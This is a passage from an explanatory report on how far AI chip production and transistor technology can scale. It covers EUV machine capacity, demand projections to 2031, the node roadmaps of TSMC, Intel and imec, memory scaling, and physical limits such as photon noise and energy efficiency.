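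That has begun to change. TSMC has raised its 2026 budget to about 50% above 2025, and ASML's customers have started to make down payments. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reports that by July they had booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027. ASML has also negotiated higher prices with its main customers, despite resistance from TSMC, and expects the full effect from 2028. The higher prices give it more reason to expand. Stratechery's complaint was fair for 2023 and 2024 but is weaker now, although no budget can make up for those years until about 2028.

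### Could older fabs make AI chips?

If EUV machines run short, chipmakers could in principle go back to 7 nm processes that need only DUV, as Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested. Nvidia's A100, made at 7 nm in 2020, performs 312 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, and a Blackwell chip performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain comes from better design, which engineers could apply to the older process. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that the world has around 150,000 wafers a month of 7 nm capacity, and hoped that using it could add another 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI chips.

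Dylan Patel agreed that this might happen if computing power became valuable enough, but he thought the comparison misleading. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit numbers, while its newer chips work best with much shorter ones. More importantly, a large AI model runs on many chips at once; DeepSeek, for example, served one of its models on groups of 160. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between neighbouring chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. An older process fits less computing power on each chip, so more of the traffic uses the slower connections. Blackwell's raw speed is only two or three times higher than that of the older Hopper generation, but its advantage is around twentyfold when both run the same models at 100 words or word fragments a second.

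This example partly weakens Patel's argument. As he says, Hopper and Blackwell use practically the same manufacturing process, so a better process can't explain the twentyfold gain. Designers achieved it through packaging, networking and number formats, and they could apply some of the same ideas at 7 nm. Huawei already joins several older dies in one package. Patel answers that some of Rubin's features won't work at 7 nm, and that any packaging technique would also help a 3 nm chip.

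The main problem with using old 7 nm fabs is scale. If a 7 nm wafer fills as much data-centre power as an N3 wafer, 150,000 wafers a month would supply 33 gigawatts of chips a year, and only if every present customer gave up its chips. If each wafer provided half the computing power of an N3 wafer, that output would match about 16 gigawatts of Rubin. The chips would still need HBM, and at five EUV layers per DRAM wafer, making the memory for 33 gigawatts would occupy nearly 50 EUV machines. Memory makers could use DUV multipatterning for some of those layers instead, since Chen counts only about ten DRAM layers too fine for a single DUV exposure. New 7 nm fabs would take about as long to build as more advanced ones. Old fabs could probably be useful only as a reserve in a severe shortage.

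### When would growth meet the limit?

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how many chips a single training run could use by 2030, rather than how many could be made in a year. Its central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. It identified packaging and HBM as the likely main limits on chip production. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, says it is plausible that AI progress will slow before 2030, continue at its present rate or speed up. It gives data and energy, not chips, as examples of possible bottlenecks.

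At present, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI has also estimated that leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so the power these chips need grows only about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 / 1.4). The table starts from Patel's 20 gigawatts in 2026 and compares this 1.8-fold growth with what EUV machines would allow under ASML's July plan, with 110 machines a year after 2028.

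| Year | Demand at present growth | Limit: half for AI, 75 wafers an hour | Limit: half for AI, faster machines | Limit: all for AI, faster machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 GW | 49 GW | 53 GW | 105 GW |
| 2027 | 36 GW | 61 GW | 70 GW | 140 GW |
| 2028 | 65 GW | 76 GW | 96 GW | 191 GW |
| 2029 | 117 GW | 92 GW | 121 GW | 242 GW |
| 2030 | 210 GW | 108 GW | 147 GW | 293 GW |
| 2031 | 378 GW | 124 GW | 172 GW | 344 GW |

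Demand reaches the lowest of these limits in 2029 and the highest in 2031. The dates are close because demand growing 1.8-fold a year doubles in about 14 months, so a limit twice as high is reached only that much later. Counting data centres outside the United States, which hold roughly a quarter of AI computing power, would bring the dates forward by about half a year. A fall in demand for AI would delay them.

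Computing power would fall behind its trend by less than chip production measured in gigawatts would, because chips do more computing per gigawatt each year. If the industry makes 100 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030 and efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year, those chips will have about 19 times the computing power of the chips sold in 2026, compared with 39 times if the trend continued. At the present rate of doubling, that is a delay of about nine months. If Nvidia's sales grew in proportion, they would reach about 440 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and a buyer that took a quarter of them would have slightly more than Epoch AI's central figure for a single training run.

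Growth would slow more after that. Adding 110 machines a year to 755 increases the total by only 15%. Once AI can't take a larger share from phones and PCs, computing power would grow about 1.6-fold a year (1.15 × 1.4) and double every 18 months instead of every nine. Most of that growth would come from better chips, so it would depend on how long chipmakers can keep improving them.

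## How do chipmakers plan to keep improving transistors?

For about forty years, chipmakers improved transistors mainly by making them smaller. Since about 2005, shrinking alone has brought much less improvement, so they have added new materials, transistor shapes and wiring methods.

### When smaller also meant faster

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years, the version now called Moore's law. Transistor counts have closely matched that forecast. Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Nvidia's Blackwell had 208 billion in 2024, a doubling every 2.0 years. But Blackwell also contains over a hundred times as much silicon, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years.

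Moore's law concerns only the number of transistors. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why smaller ones were also faster without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the charge the transistor needs per volt. Suppose every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its former size:

| Change after one shrink | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays the same |
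|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 |

The middle column is Dennard scaling, which ended around 2005 because a transistor that switches at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is off. Lowering the switching threshold by a tenth of a volt increases leakage roughly tenfold. Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts to a little over 1, and in the twenty years since, they have fallen only to about 0.7. Processor clock speeds stopped rising at a few gigahertz, and designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations in parallel. This suits AI, whose calculations are easy to divide among thousands of small units.

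Chipmakers have also found ways to fit more circuits into the same area without shrinking the wires. Logic chips consist largely of standard cells, ready-made blocks that sit in rows. Engineers measure a cell's height in tracks, the number of parallel wires that fit across it. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* lists six tracks for the 2 nm generation, 5.5 for the next two (A14 and A10) and 4.5 for the one after that (A7). If the wire spacing stayed the same, going from six tracks to 4.5 would make each cell 25% shorter, but the transistors inside would have to work in less space, which is difficult to achieve.

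### From fins to nanosheets

Current in a transistor flows through a channel between two contacts, the source and the drain. The gate's electric field turns the current on and off. When the channel is very short, the drain's field also affects it, and current leaks through even when the gate is off. Surrounding more of the channel with the gate reduces this leakage.

In older transistors, the gate lay flat on top of the channel. In 2011, Intel began making chips whose channels stood up as thin fins, with the gate on three sides. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of horizontal silicon sheets, and the gate completely surrounds each sheet. Designers can make the sheets wider for more current or narrower for less power, whereas with the earlier design they could only add or remove whole fins.

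A fab makes the sheets roughly like this:

1. It grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, each a few nanometres thick.
2. It etches the layers into narrow ridges and lays a temporary gate across them.
3. It cuts away the ridge on both sides of the temporary gate and grows the source and drain against the cut ends.
4. It removes the temporary gate and dissolves the silicon-germanium, which leaves the silicon sheets hanging between source and drain like shelves.
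5. It coats every sheet with an insulator and fills the remaining gaps with metal to form the real gate.

Step 4 needs an etch that dissolves one material and hardly touches another that is mostly the same element.

Samsung made the first chips with nanosheet transistors in 2022. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC followed with its N2 process in the fourth quarter of 2025, but N2 brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Intel's 18A process also uses nanosheets. TechSpot (2026) put 18A output in July at about 30,000 wafers a month, nearly all for Intel's own products.

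imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* expects nanosheets to last for at least three generations. For the last of these, imec proposes the forksheet, which uses an insulating wall to let neighbouring transistors sit closer together. In the first design the wall covered one side of each channel, so the gate surrounded only three sides, and chipmakers worried that it would lose control again. imec has since moved the wall to the edge of the cell. Its evidence that this works better comes from simulations.

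### Moving the power wires to the back

A processor that draws 1,000 watts at 0.7 volts needs about 1,400 amperes. At that current, wires with a resistance of just 25 millionths of an ohm lose 5% of the voltage. The supply voltage must be higher to compensate, which wastes about a tenth of the electricity because power rises with the square of voltage. Conventional chips make the problem worse by delivering power through a dozen or more layers of ever thinner wiring, where power wires take up space that signal wires need.

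Chipmakers are moving the power wires to the opposite side of the transistors from the signal wires. The fab builds the transistors and signal wiring as usual, bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer, and removes almost all of the original silicon from the back. It then adds thick power wires there. In Intel's 18A process, small vertical connections carry power past the transistors to their front. TSMC's A16 process connects the power wires directly to the transistors' sources or drains from the back, which saves space but requires more precise alignment.

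Intel (2026) reported that circuits using its method took up 11% less area than those with similar front-side wiring, and that their sudden voltage dips were ten times smaller. Designers could use this for up to 6% more speed or over 15% less power. One drawback is heat, because the thick silicon that used to spread it sideways is gone. Intel says its improved version, 18A-P, has 20% to 40% better thermal resistance.

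Intel has sold chips with back-side power since 2025. TSMC is later, and reports seem to disagree about when its version, A16, will enter volume production. In April, TSMC's deputy chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, said A16 would be ready in 2026 but that volume production would begin in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). In August, *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026) relayed a Taiwanese report that volume production would begin in the fourth quarter of 2026. The difference matters little to buyers, because a wafer started in that quarter would not become finished chips until 2027.

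### What each node adds

The companies' own figures show how the gains have changed. The last column is the start of volume production, planned or actual.

| Node | Compared with | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | up to +30% | −55% | 3× (logic) | 2018 |
| N3E | N5 | +20% | over −30% | 1.6× (logic) | 2023 |
| N2 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.15× (mixed) | Late 2025 |
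| A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10× (mixed) | 2027 |
| A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.2× (mixed) | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | – | – | 1.06× (logic) | 2029 |
| Intel 18A-P | 18A | +9% | −18% | – | Trial production in 2026 |

Customers can get the full speed gain or the full power reduction, but not both. "Mixed" density is for a chip that is 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits, so it improves less than logic density does. N7's gains look especially large because TSMC compares it with a node two generations older.

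Even so, progress in density has slowed. From N3E to A14, TSMC's mixed density should rise 1.38-fold (1.15 × 1.2) in about five years, or 7% a year, compared with the 41% a year needed to double every two years. Energy efficiency is improving faster, by about 14% a year, because two power reductions of 25% to 30% almost halve the energy per calculation over the same five years. For a data centre that can't get more electricity, this is probably worth more than the gain in density.

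The A14 figures are still targets, but in July TSMC's test chips reached close to 90% of the intended transistor performance, and close to 90% of its test memories worked. Wei said developing such a node and bringing it to high volume now takes five to seven years. A13 is mostly A14 printed at 97% of its length and width, which reduces each chip's area by 6% without a new design.

TSMC also now offers different nodes to different customers. Phone makers get a cheaper new node every year, while makers of AI chips get one with back-side power every two years, first A16 and then A12 in 2029.

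### Stacked transistors

A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) consists of an n-type and a p-type transistor stacked one on top of the other. Because the two no longer sit side by side, a standard cell can be much shorter. Wccftech reports that this could eventually raise logic density by up to 80%. The gain falls short of a doubling because connections to the lower transistor take up room.

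Chipmakers can build the stack in two ways. In the sequential method, a fab finishes the lower transistors, bonds a fresh layer of silicon on top and makes the upper ones there, keeping the wafer cool enough not to damage those below. In the monolithic method, it grows one tall stack of layers and makes both transistors from it. imec's *CFET to complete the nanosheet family in the logic technology roadmap* calls the monolithic method the fastest path to production, although the fab must etch and fill a much deeper structure. Back-side wiring helps because it can reach the lower transistor from below. imec has made a working device with such a contact.

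In June 2026 Intel showed monolithic CFET inverters, the simplest logic circuits, with gates 45 nm apart. The gates in its 18A-P process are 50 nm apart, so the CFET devices are already small enough. But an inverter needs only one transistor of each type, and nobody has shown that a fab can make billions of these transistors with a good yield.

imec's 2026 roadmap puts CFETs at A7, which it expects in 2033, according to Tom's Hardware. Chipmakers worry about paying for such a large change and then getting only one or two nodes out of it. imec's answer is a cell with two rows of CFETs that share the wiring between them, which Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec proposes double row CFET for the A7 technology node* says reduces the height from four tracks to 3.5.

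### Channels a few atoms thick

CFETs save area but still need a silicon channel, and in *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, imec expects leakage in short channels to become a problem again. A thinner channel would give the gate better control over the current, but electrons move poorly through silicon only a few nanometres thick because they scatter off its rough surfaces.

Some other materials form smooth sheets naturally. Clarke's *IMEC adds 2D semiconductor channels to logic scaling roadmap* describes imec's interest in transition metal dichalcogenides, compounds such as molybdenum disulphide. A single sheet is three atoms thick, with a layer of metal between two layers of sulphur or a similar element. Researchers still have to grow these sheets over whole wafers with few defects and make low-resistance metal contacts to them.

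These channels would count as a new paradigm because they replace silicon in the transistor. A roadmap that Wccftech reports puts the first ones in 2043, though its dates for other nodes are somewhat later than imec's current dates.

### High-NA EUV enters production

In July 2026, Intel became the first company to use High-NA EUV for high-volume logic chips, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel uses it in Oregon to print certain 18A layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors, with yields matching those of low-NA machines. By September, Intel had exposed more than a million wafers on High-NA machines, including wafers for tests and research.

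This is good evidence that the machines work, but they haven't yet improved the transistors. Intel can print the same layers on either type of machine, so processors made with High-NA are no denser than the others. For now, the new machines increase output by freeing some capacity on the old ones. Intel plans to rely more on High-NA machines for 14A, its next node.

TSMC has held off on High-NA, mainly because of the price. In April, Zhang called it "very, very expensive," though he said of his engineers, "One day they may have to use it." A High-NA machine costs about twice as much as a low-NA one. If both expose wafers at the same rate, High-NA starts to save money only on layers where one exposure replaces about two low-NA exposures, or somewhat fewer once the fab counts the etching and deposition it saves.

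The halved exposure field is big enough for a laptop processor, but larger AI chips would need stitching or a new design. ASML (2026) and TSMC are therefore promoting masks twice as long, which would restore the full field. They hope to have a pilot line by 2031 and start production by 2033. TSMC plans to start using High-NA with ordinary masks in 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*).

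Other companies are in between. Samsung has been slower than Intel to adopt High-NA EUV machines for logic because it doubts the financial return, but it plans to use them for DRAM by 2028, according to *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus* (Chen, 2026). *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) reports that ten High-NA machines were operating at four customers in September.

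### Larger packages and stacked chips

Designers can also improve an AI processor by putting more dies in the package. TSMC (2026) plans a 14-field CoWoS package for 2028 that should hold about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks, compared with two dies and eight stacks in Blackwell. A 40-field version planned for 2029 would cover almost half a wafer.

Such packages help chips keep improving but do little to increase output, since ten dies use five times as much wafer area as two. Their main benefit is faster communication that uses much less energy, because data inside a package travels only a few millimetres or centimetres instead of crossing a circuit board.

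Stacking logic dies on each other shortens the distance further. TSMC bonds the copper contacts of two dies without solder, and plans to do this with two A14 dies from 2029. The A14 pair would have 1.8 times as many connections per area as a pair of N2 dies. The lower die is hard to cool, though, so the method suits memory and less active circuits better than two layers of busy processors.

### DRAM also grows upwards

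A DRAM cell is a transistor with a capacitor, which holds the charge. Makers have shrunk the cell by making the capacitor taller and narrower, but they have little room left to continue. Their next step is to stand the transistor upright beneath the capacitor. This would reduce the cell's area from 6F² to 4F², where F is the width of the smallest feature the fab can print, so 50% more cells would fit in the same area.

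Three-dimensional DRAM would go further by laying the capacitors on their sides and stacking many layers of cells, as makers of flash memory already do. Unlike HBM, which stacks finished dies, it would have all its layers within one die. Density would then depend mostly on the number of layers. Makers would rely more on deposition and etching, so they might need fewer EUV exposures, which would ease the shortage of EUV machines. But the cells in each layer must hold their charge as well as normal cells do, and the fab has to etch extremely deep, straight holes through all the layers. In 2024 SK Hynix reported a yield of 56% for test devices with five layers. A competitive product would need dozens, so three-dimensional DRAM is unlikely to contribute much before the 2030s.

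### How much of the progress in AI chips came from transistors?

Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its Blackwell B200 of 2024 make a useful comparison. TSMC made the A100 at 7 nm and makes the B200 with 4NP, a member of the N5 family. At the shortest floating-point format each supports well for AI, the A100 performs 312 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, and the B200 about 9,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. That is a 29-fold increase, which breaks down as follows:

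| Source of the gain | Change | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 bits to 4 bits | 4.00 |
| Packaging | One die to two | 2.00 |
| Transistors per die | 54 billion to 104 billion | 1.92 |
| Clock speed | 1.41 GHz to about 1.85 GHz | 1.31 |
| Design (the remainder) | More calculations per transistor and cycle | 1.43 |
| Total | | 29 |

The dies are about the same size, so the better process accounts for the extra transistors and for at least part of the higher clock speed. Together these give a factor of 2.5, or a little over a quarter of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If both chips use 16-bit numbers, the gain is only 7.2-fold and the process accounts for almost half of it.

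This count leaves out energy. The B200 draws 1,000 watts, compared with 400 for the A100. TSMC said N5 would use 30% less power than N7 at the same speed, so a B200 made at 7 nm would draw about 1,400 watts. Nvidia could perhaps have built such a chip, but it would have needed four dies instead of two, used twice as much wafer area, and been much harder to cool.

Peak speed also doesn't measure improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The difference is due to a better balance between calculation, memory and communication, which comes mostly from design and packaging.

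Shorter numbers, the largest factor in the table, can provide little further improvement. Packages can keep growing for some years, but larger packages require more wafers. TSMC's planned nodes would increase work per watt by about 14% a year. For AI chips to keep doing 40% more work per watt each year, designers would have to find another 23% a year (1.4 / 1.14) without much help from number formats.

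## Where could physics or cost stop that improvement?

TSMC's published roadmap runs to 2029 and imec's to 2038, and both include steps that nobody has yet taken in a fab. The most immediate doubt is about EUV light, because each exposure contains surprisingly few photons.

### Too few photons

Photons carry more energy at shorter wavelengths. An EUV photon has 92 electronvolts, 14 times as much as a photon of 193 nm (DUV) light, so the same dose of energy contains one-fourteenth as many photons. At the standard dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, EUV delivers about 20 photons to each square nanometre of resist, compared with about 290 for DUV.

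Photons land at random. If an area receives N of them on average, the typical deviation is √N, or 1/√N as a share of the average. A round contact hole 20 nm across, which will connect a transistor to the wiring above it, has an area of 314 nm² and receives about 6,400 EUV photons. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, or 1,280, the typical variation from hole to hole is 2.8% (1/√1,280). With DUV light it would be 0.7%, although DUV cannot print such a small hole in one exposure. At the edge of the hole, a patch of 2 by 2 nm absorbs about 16 photons, give or take four, which is one reason edges come out ragged.

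A variation of 2.8% does no harm to most holes, but one missing hole can ruin a chip, and a large processor die has about 100 billion transistors. If one layer has 100 billion holes, the hole that gets the least light will typically get 19% less than intended, which is 6.7 standard deviations below the average. This is why, as SemiWiki explains, engineers have to plan for variations of at least six standard deviations in each direction.

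Shintake says large-scale production of logic needs fewer than three failures per 100 billion contacts. At a rate of three, a phone chip with 10 billion contact holes in the layer would average 0.3 failures, and 74% of chips would have none. The large die, with 100 billion holes, would average three failures, and only 5% of dies would have none. To lose no more than a tenth of the large dies to this layer, a fab would have to keep failures to about one per trillion holes, unless spare circuits can replace the broken ones.

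Actual failure rates are higher than photon counts alone suggest. An absorbed photon frees an electron, which frees several more, and together they change the resist a few nanometres from where the photon landed. The number of electrons also varies at random. Chen's *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process* discusses 2025 measurements in which roughly one in a million 22 nm holes failed at a dose of nearly 90 millijoules. Chen is a persistent critic of EUV, but he also cites a Samsung and ASML paper with similar results. At that rate, a large die would have 100,000 bad holes and TSMC could not sell any N3 processors. TSMC does sell them, so failure rates in production must be much lower, perhaps because real chips place fewer holes this close together or because fabs split the holes between exposures.

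Fabs can adjust the size of the holes, but only within a narrow window. *EUV lithography sailing along the stochastic cliffs*, a 2019 imec paper, reports that missing holes become almost exponentially more common as holes get smaller, while merged holes become more common as they get larger. The safe range narrows as the pattern gets denser. One pattern of lines had some failures at every width.

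More light reduces the variation, but halving it takes four times the dose. The older ASML machine that exposes 135 wafers an hour at 30 millijoules would expose only about 47 at 120. Smaller features need a higher dose just to keep the variation the same. A 14 nm hole has half the area of a 20 nm one, so it needs twice the dose to get the same number of photons. ASML's 1,000-watt light source is two-thirds brighter than the best one now in use, so it could not double the dose without slowing production. More light also helps less than the photon count suggests. imec found that it reduced unwanted bridges between lines but not breaks in them, and SemiWiki's *How Secondary Electrons Worsen EUV Stochastics* argues that at high doses the randomness of the electrons becomes the main source of variation.

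Random errors already keep fabs from using the full resolution of their machines. SemiWiki's *Closing the Stochastics Resolution Gap* (2025) summarises a white paper by Fractilia, which sells tools for measuring such errors and so has a commercial interest in the problem. According to Fractilia, EUV can print a half-pitch of 12 nm in the laboratory but only 16 to 18 nm in volume production. A pattern at 17 nm takes up about twice the area of the same pattern at 12 nm.

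Better resists are the most promising way to reduce photon noise. Resists that contain metal oxides absorb more EUV light, and a resist that absorbs twice as many photons reduces the noise as much as doubling the dose would, without slowing the machine. This improvement is also limited, since a resist that absorbed all the photons instead of a fifth of them would reduce the noise by only a factor of 2.2. Fabs can also smooth rough edges during etching, or use spacers to form lines whose width depends on the thickness of a film. Levinson and Brunner warned before EUV entered volume production that the usual resists might need replacing, and metal oxide resists are now beginning to replace them. Photon noise probably won't stop chipmakers from printing smaller features, but each reduction in size will take more machine time than the last.

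### Leaky transistors and narrow wires

Even with perfect printing, transistors would not get much closer together. Their spacing is usually measured by gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, which must fit the gate, an electrical contact and two insulating spacers. The table uses imec's forecast, from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The last column multiplies gate pitch by cell height, a common proxy for logic area.

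| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Area compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | In production | 48 nm | 132 nm | 100% |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 82% |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 65% |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 53% |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 42% |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 31% |

If imec is right, the same area will hold 3.2 times as much logic in 2038 as it does now. That is an increase of 9% to 10% a year, mostly from shorter and stacked cells.

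Leakage is one obstacle to a smaller gate pitch. TechInsights' *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* says that fin transistors had reached the point where a shorter gate would lose control of the channel. Nanosheets made somewhat shorter gates possible, but *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of carbon nanotube transistors, explains that below about 5 nm electrons tunnel directly from source to drain. Tunnelling is a quantum effect in which a particle crosses a barrier it doesn't have enough energy to climb. Even a gate that completely surrounds the channel can't prevent it.

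Silicon has not reached that point. Intel has built working nanosheet transistors with gates 6 nm long, according to Semiconductor Digest. It found that making the silicon sheets thinner than 4 nm hardly improved control, and it put the practical limit at 3 nm. If gates in production are about 15 nm long, shortening them to 6 nm would take 9 nm off the pitch. Any further reduction would have to come from the contacts and spacers.

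Wires carry signals more slowly as they shrink. If engineers reduce a wire's width and height to 0.7 of their former size, its resistance per millimetre doubles while its capacitance per millimetre stays about the same, so a signal takes about twice as long to travel the same distance.

Copper has two further problems. *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026) notes that electrons in copper travel about 39 nm on average before they scatter. In a narrower wire, they keep hitting the sides. Copper atoms also drift into the surrounding insulation, so fabs have to line each wire with a barrier. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) says that this lining cannot get much thinner without making the wire unreliable. Suppose the lining is 2 nm thick on both sides and the bottom. A wire 14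 nm wide and 28 nm tall then contains 260 nm² of copper in cross-section, while a wire 10 nm wide and 20 nm tall contains only 108 nm². The wire's total cross-section roughly halves, but the copper area shrinks by a factor of 2.4.

Ruthenium could replace copper in the narrowest wires. Its bulk resistivity is about four times higher, but its electrons travel only 6.7 nm between collisions, compared with 39 nm in copper, so collisions with the walls of a narrow wire add proportionally much less resistance. In very thin wires, resistance depends roughly on bulk resistivity multiplied by that distance. The product is about 66 for copper (1.7 μΩ·cm × 39 nm) and 48 for ruthenium (7.1 μΩ·cm × 6.7 nm), which would make ruthenium's resistance about a quarter lower, or lower still if it can use a thinner lining. This would offset only part of the resistance increase from one shrink. Introducing a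 new wiring metal also carries some risk, as Intel found when it introduced cobalt at 10 nm.

Heat is a smaller worry for ordinary chips than for stacked ones. TSMC's targets imply that, at the same speed, a square millimetre of A14 would give off about a quarter less heat than one of N3E, although designers usually use some of that saving to raise speed. However, imec has calculated that back-side power wiring could raise temperatures by about 14°C. Cooling is harder still when memory sits on top of a processor, but *Imec halves peak temperatures in 3D HBM-on-GPU AI chips* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that imec halved the peak temperature of such a stack by changing both the technology and the design of the system.

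### Memory cells have stopped shrinking

Processors keep the data they need most urgently in static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits on the same die as the logic and uses six transistors to store each bit. TSMC's dense SRAM cell covered 0.021 square micrometres on its N5 process. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), the first version of N3 reduced this by 5%, but N3E, the version most customers use, went back to 0.021. TSMC's *Memory* and IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) both give 0.021 for N2, and the IEEE Spectrum article reports the same cell size for Intel's 18A.

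TSMC still fitted 10% more memory into a given area at N2 by improving the circuits around the cells. It can't repeat that gain many times, because at N2's density of 38.1 million bits per square millimetre, the cells alone take up 80% of the space. Removing all the other circuits would increase density by only another 25%.

Logic kept shrinking in recent nodes partly because designers used fewer fins per transistor. The densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor, so they couldn't shrink this way. WikiChip Fuse gives the example of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, where SRAM takes up 18% of the area at N16, 22% at N5 and nearly 30% at N3. If the logic on the N3 chip then shrank by the factor of 3.2 in imec's roadmap and the SRAM stayed the same size, the chip would shrink only twofold, and SRAM would fill more than half of it.

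An SRAM cell is no smaller at N2 than at N5, so designers can put much of the memory on a separate, cheaper die and bond it to the processor. They could also stack the cell itself. *A Process-Aware Hybrid Si/IGO Monolithic-3D 6T SRAM with BEOL Pass-Gates* (2026) proposes moving two of the six transistors up into the wiring layers and making them from an indium oxide instead of silicon. The evidence so far comes from simulations based on measurements of real transistors. AI processors keep most of their data in HBM, so the lack of SRAM scaling affects them less than designs meant to hold a whole model in SRAM.

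### How much more efficient could silicon become?

Density matters less if each calculation uses less energy, and here physics seems to leave more room. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that silicon processors could become about 200 times more efficient than Nvidia's H100. (CMOS is the standard way of building logic from complementary pairs of transistors.) They added up the two largest uses of energy, switching transistors and charging wires:

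energy per calculation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²

The first term starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A reliable switch needs ten to several hundred times as much energy. For each input, Ho and colleagues chose a range of values that the best possible processor might reach.

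| Input | Today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10⁻¹⁶ J or more | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per 4-bit calculation | – | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per calculation | – | 30 to 3,000 |
| Length of each wire | About 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Capacitance per centimetre | About 2 pF | 0.2 to 2 pF |
| Supply voltage | About 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ calculations per joule with 4-bit numbers. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit calculation would use 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the answer could easily be 40 or 1,000. If efficiency keeps improving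 by 40% a year, a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years from the H100's launch in 2022, until 2038. A 40-fold gain would take until 2033, and a 1,000-fold gain until 2043.

The result depends heavily on voltage, which is squared in the calculation. At room temperature, it takes at least 60 millivolts to change a transistor's current tenfold, so with a 0.1-volt supply the current would differ by less than a factor of 50 between on and off. Ho and colleagues cite an argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. If every other input is at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, the headroom is about 400-fold at 0.25 volts but only about 115-fold at 0.6 volts. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) cite the same obstacle in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* when they argue that conventional chips are near their limits. Several of them work for a company developing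 an alternative, but their point about voltage is reasonable.

The assumption about number formats has the opposite effect. Nvidia's B200 does only four times as many calculations per joule at 4 bits as at 16 bits, rather than 16 times as many. When compared at 4 bits, the chip's efficiency is still about 1/500 of the estimated limit.

The model also leaves out most of the energy needed to move data. Ho and colleagues counted mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic units, but by their figures, fetching one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules, as much as 33 calculations with 16-bit numbers. A real processor could therefore stop improving well before its arithmetic does. The estimate applies only to digital chips that turn the energy of each switching operation into heat. Circuits that recover some of that energy could in principle go further, but would need a very different design.

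Energy could eventually also limit how far costs fall. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if the chip were free, its calculations would be only 11 times cheaper, and any further reduction would have to come from better energy efficiency or cheaper power.

### Do transistors still get cheaper?

For decades, the cost of a transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Foundries keep their costs secret, but wafer prices give a rough idea of what has happened since. The first three prices in the table are estimates that Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University published in 2020. The other two circulate in the trade press. The last column assumes that transistors fill the whole wafer as densely as the process allows and that all of them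 work.

| Node | First volume production | Price per wafer | Transistors per mm² | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 | 2015 | $4,000 | 29 million | $1.95 |
| N7 | 2018 | $9,300 | 91 million | $1.45 |
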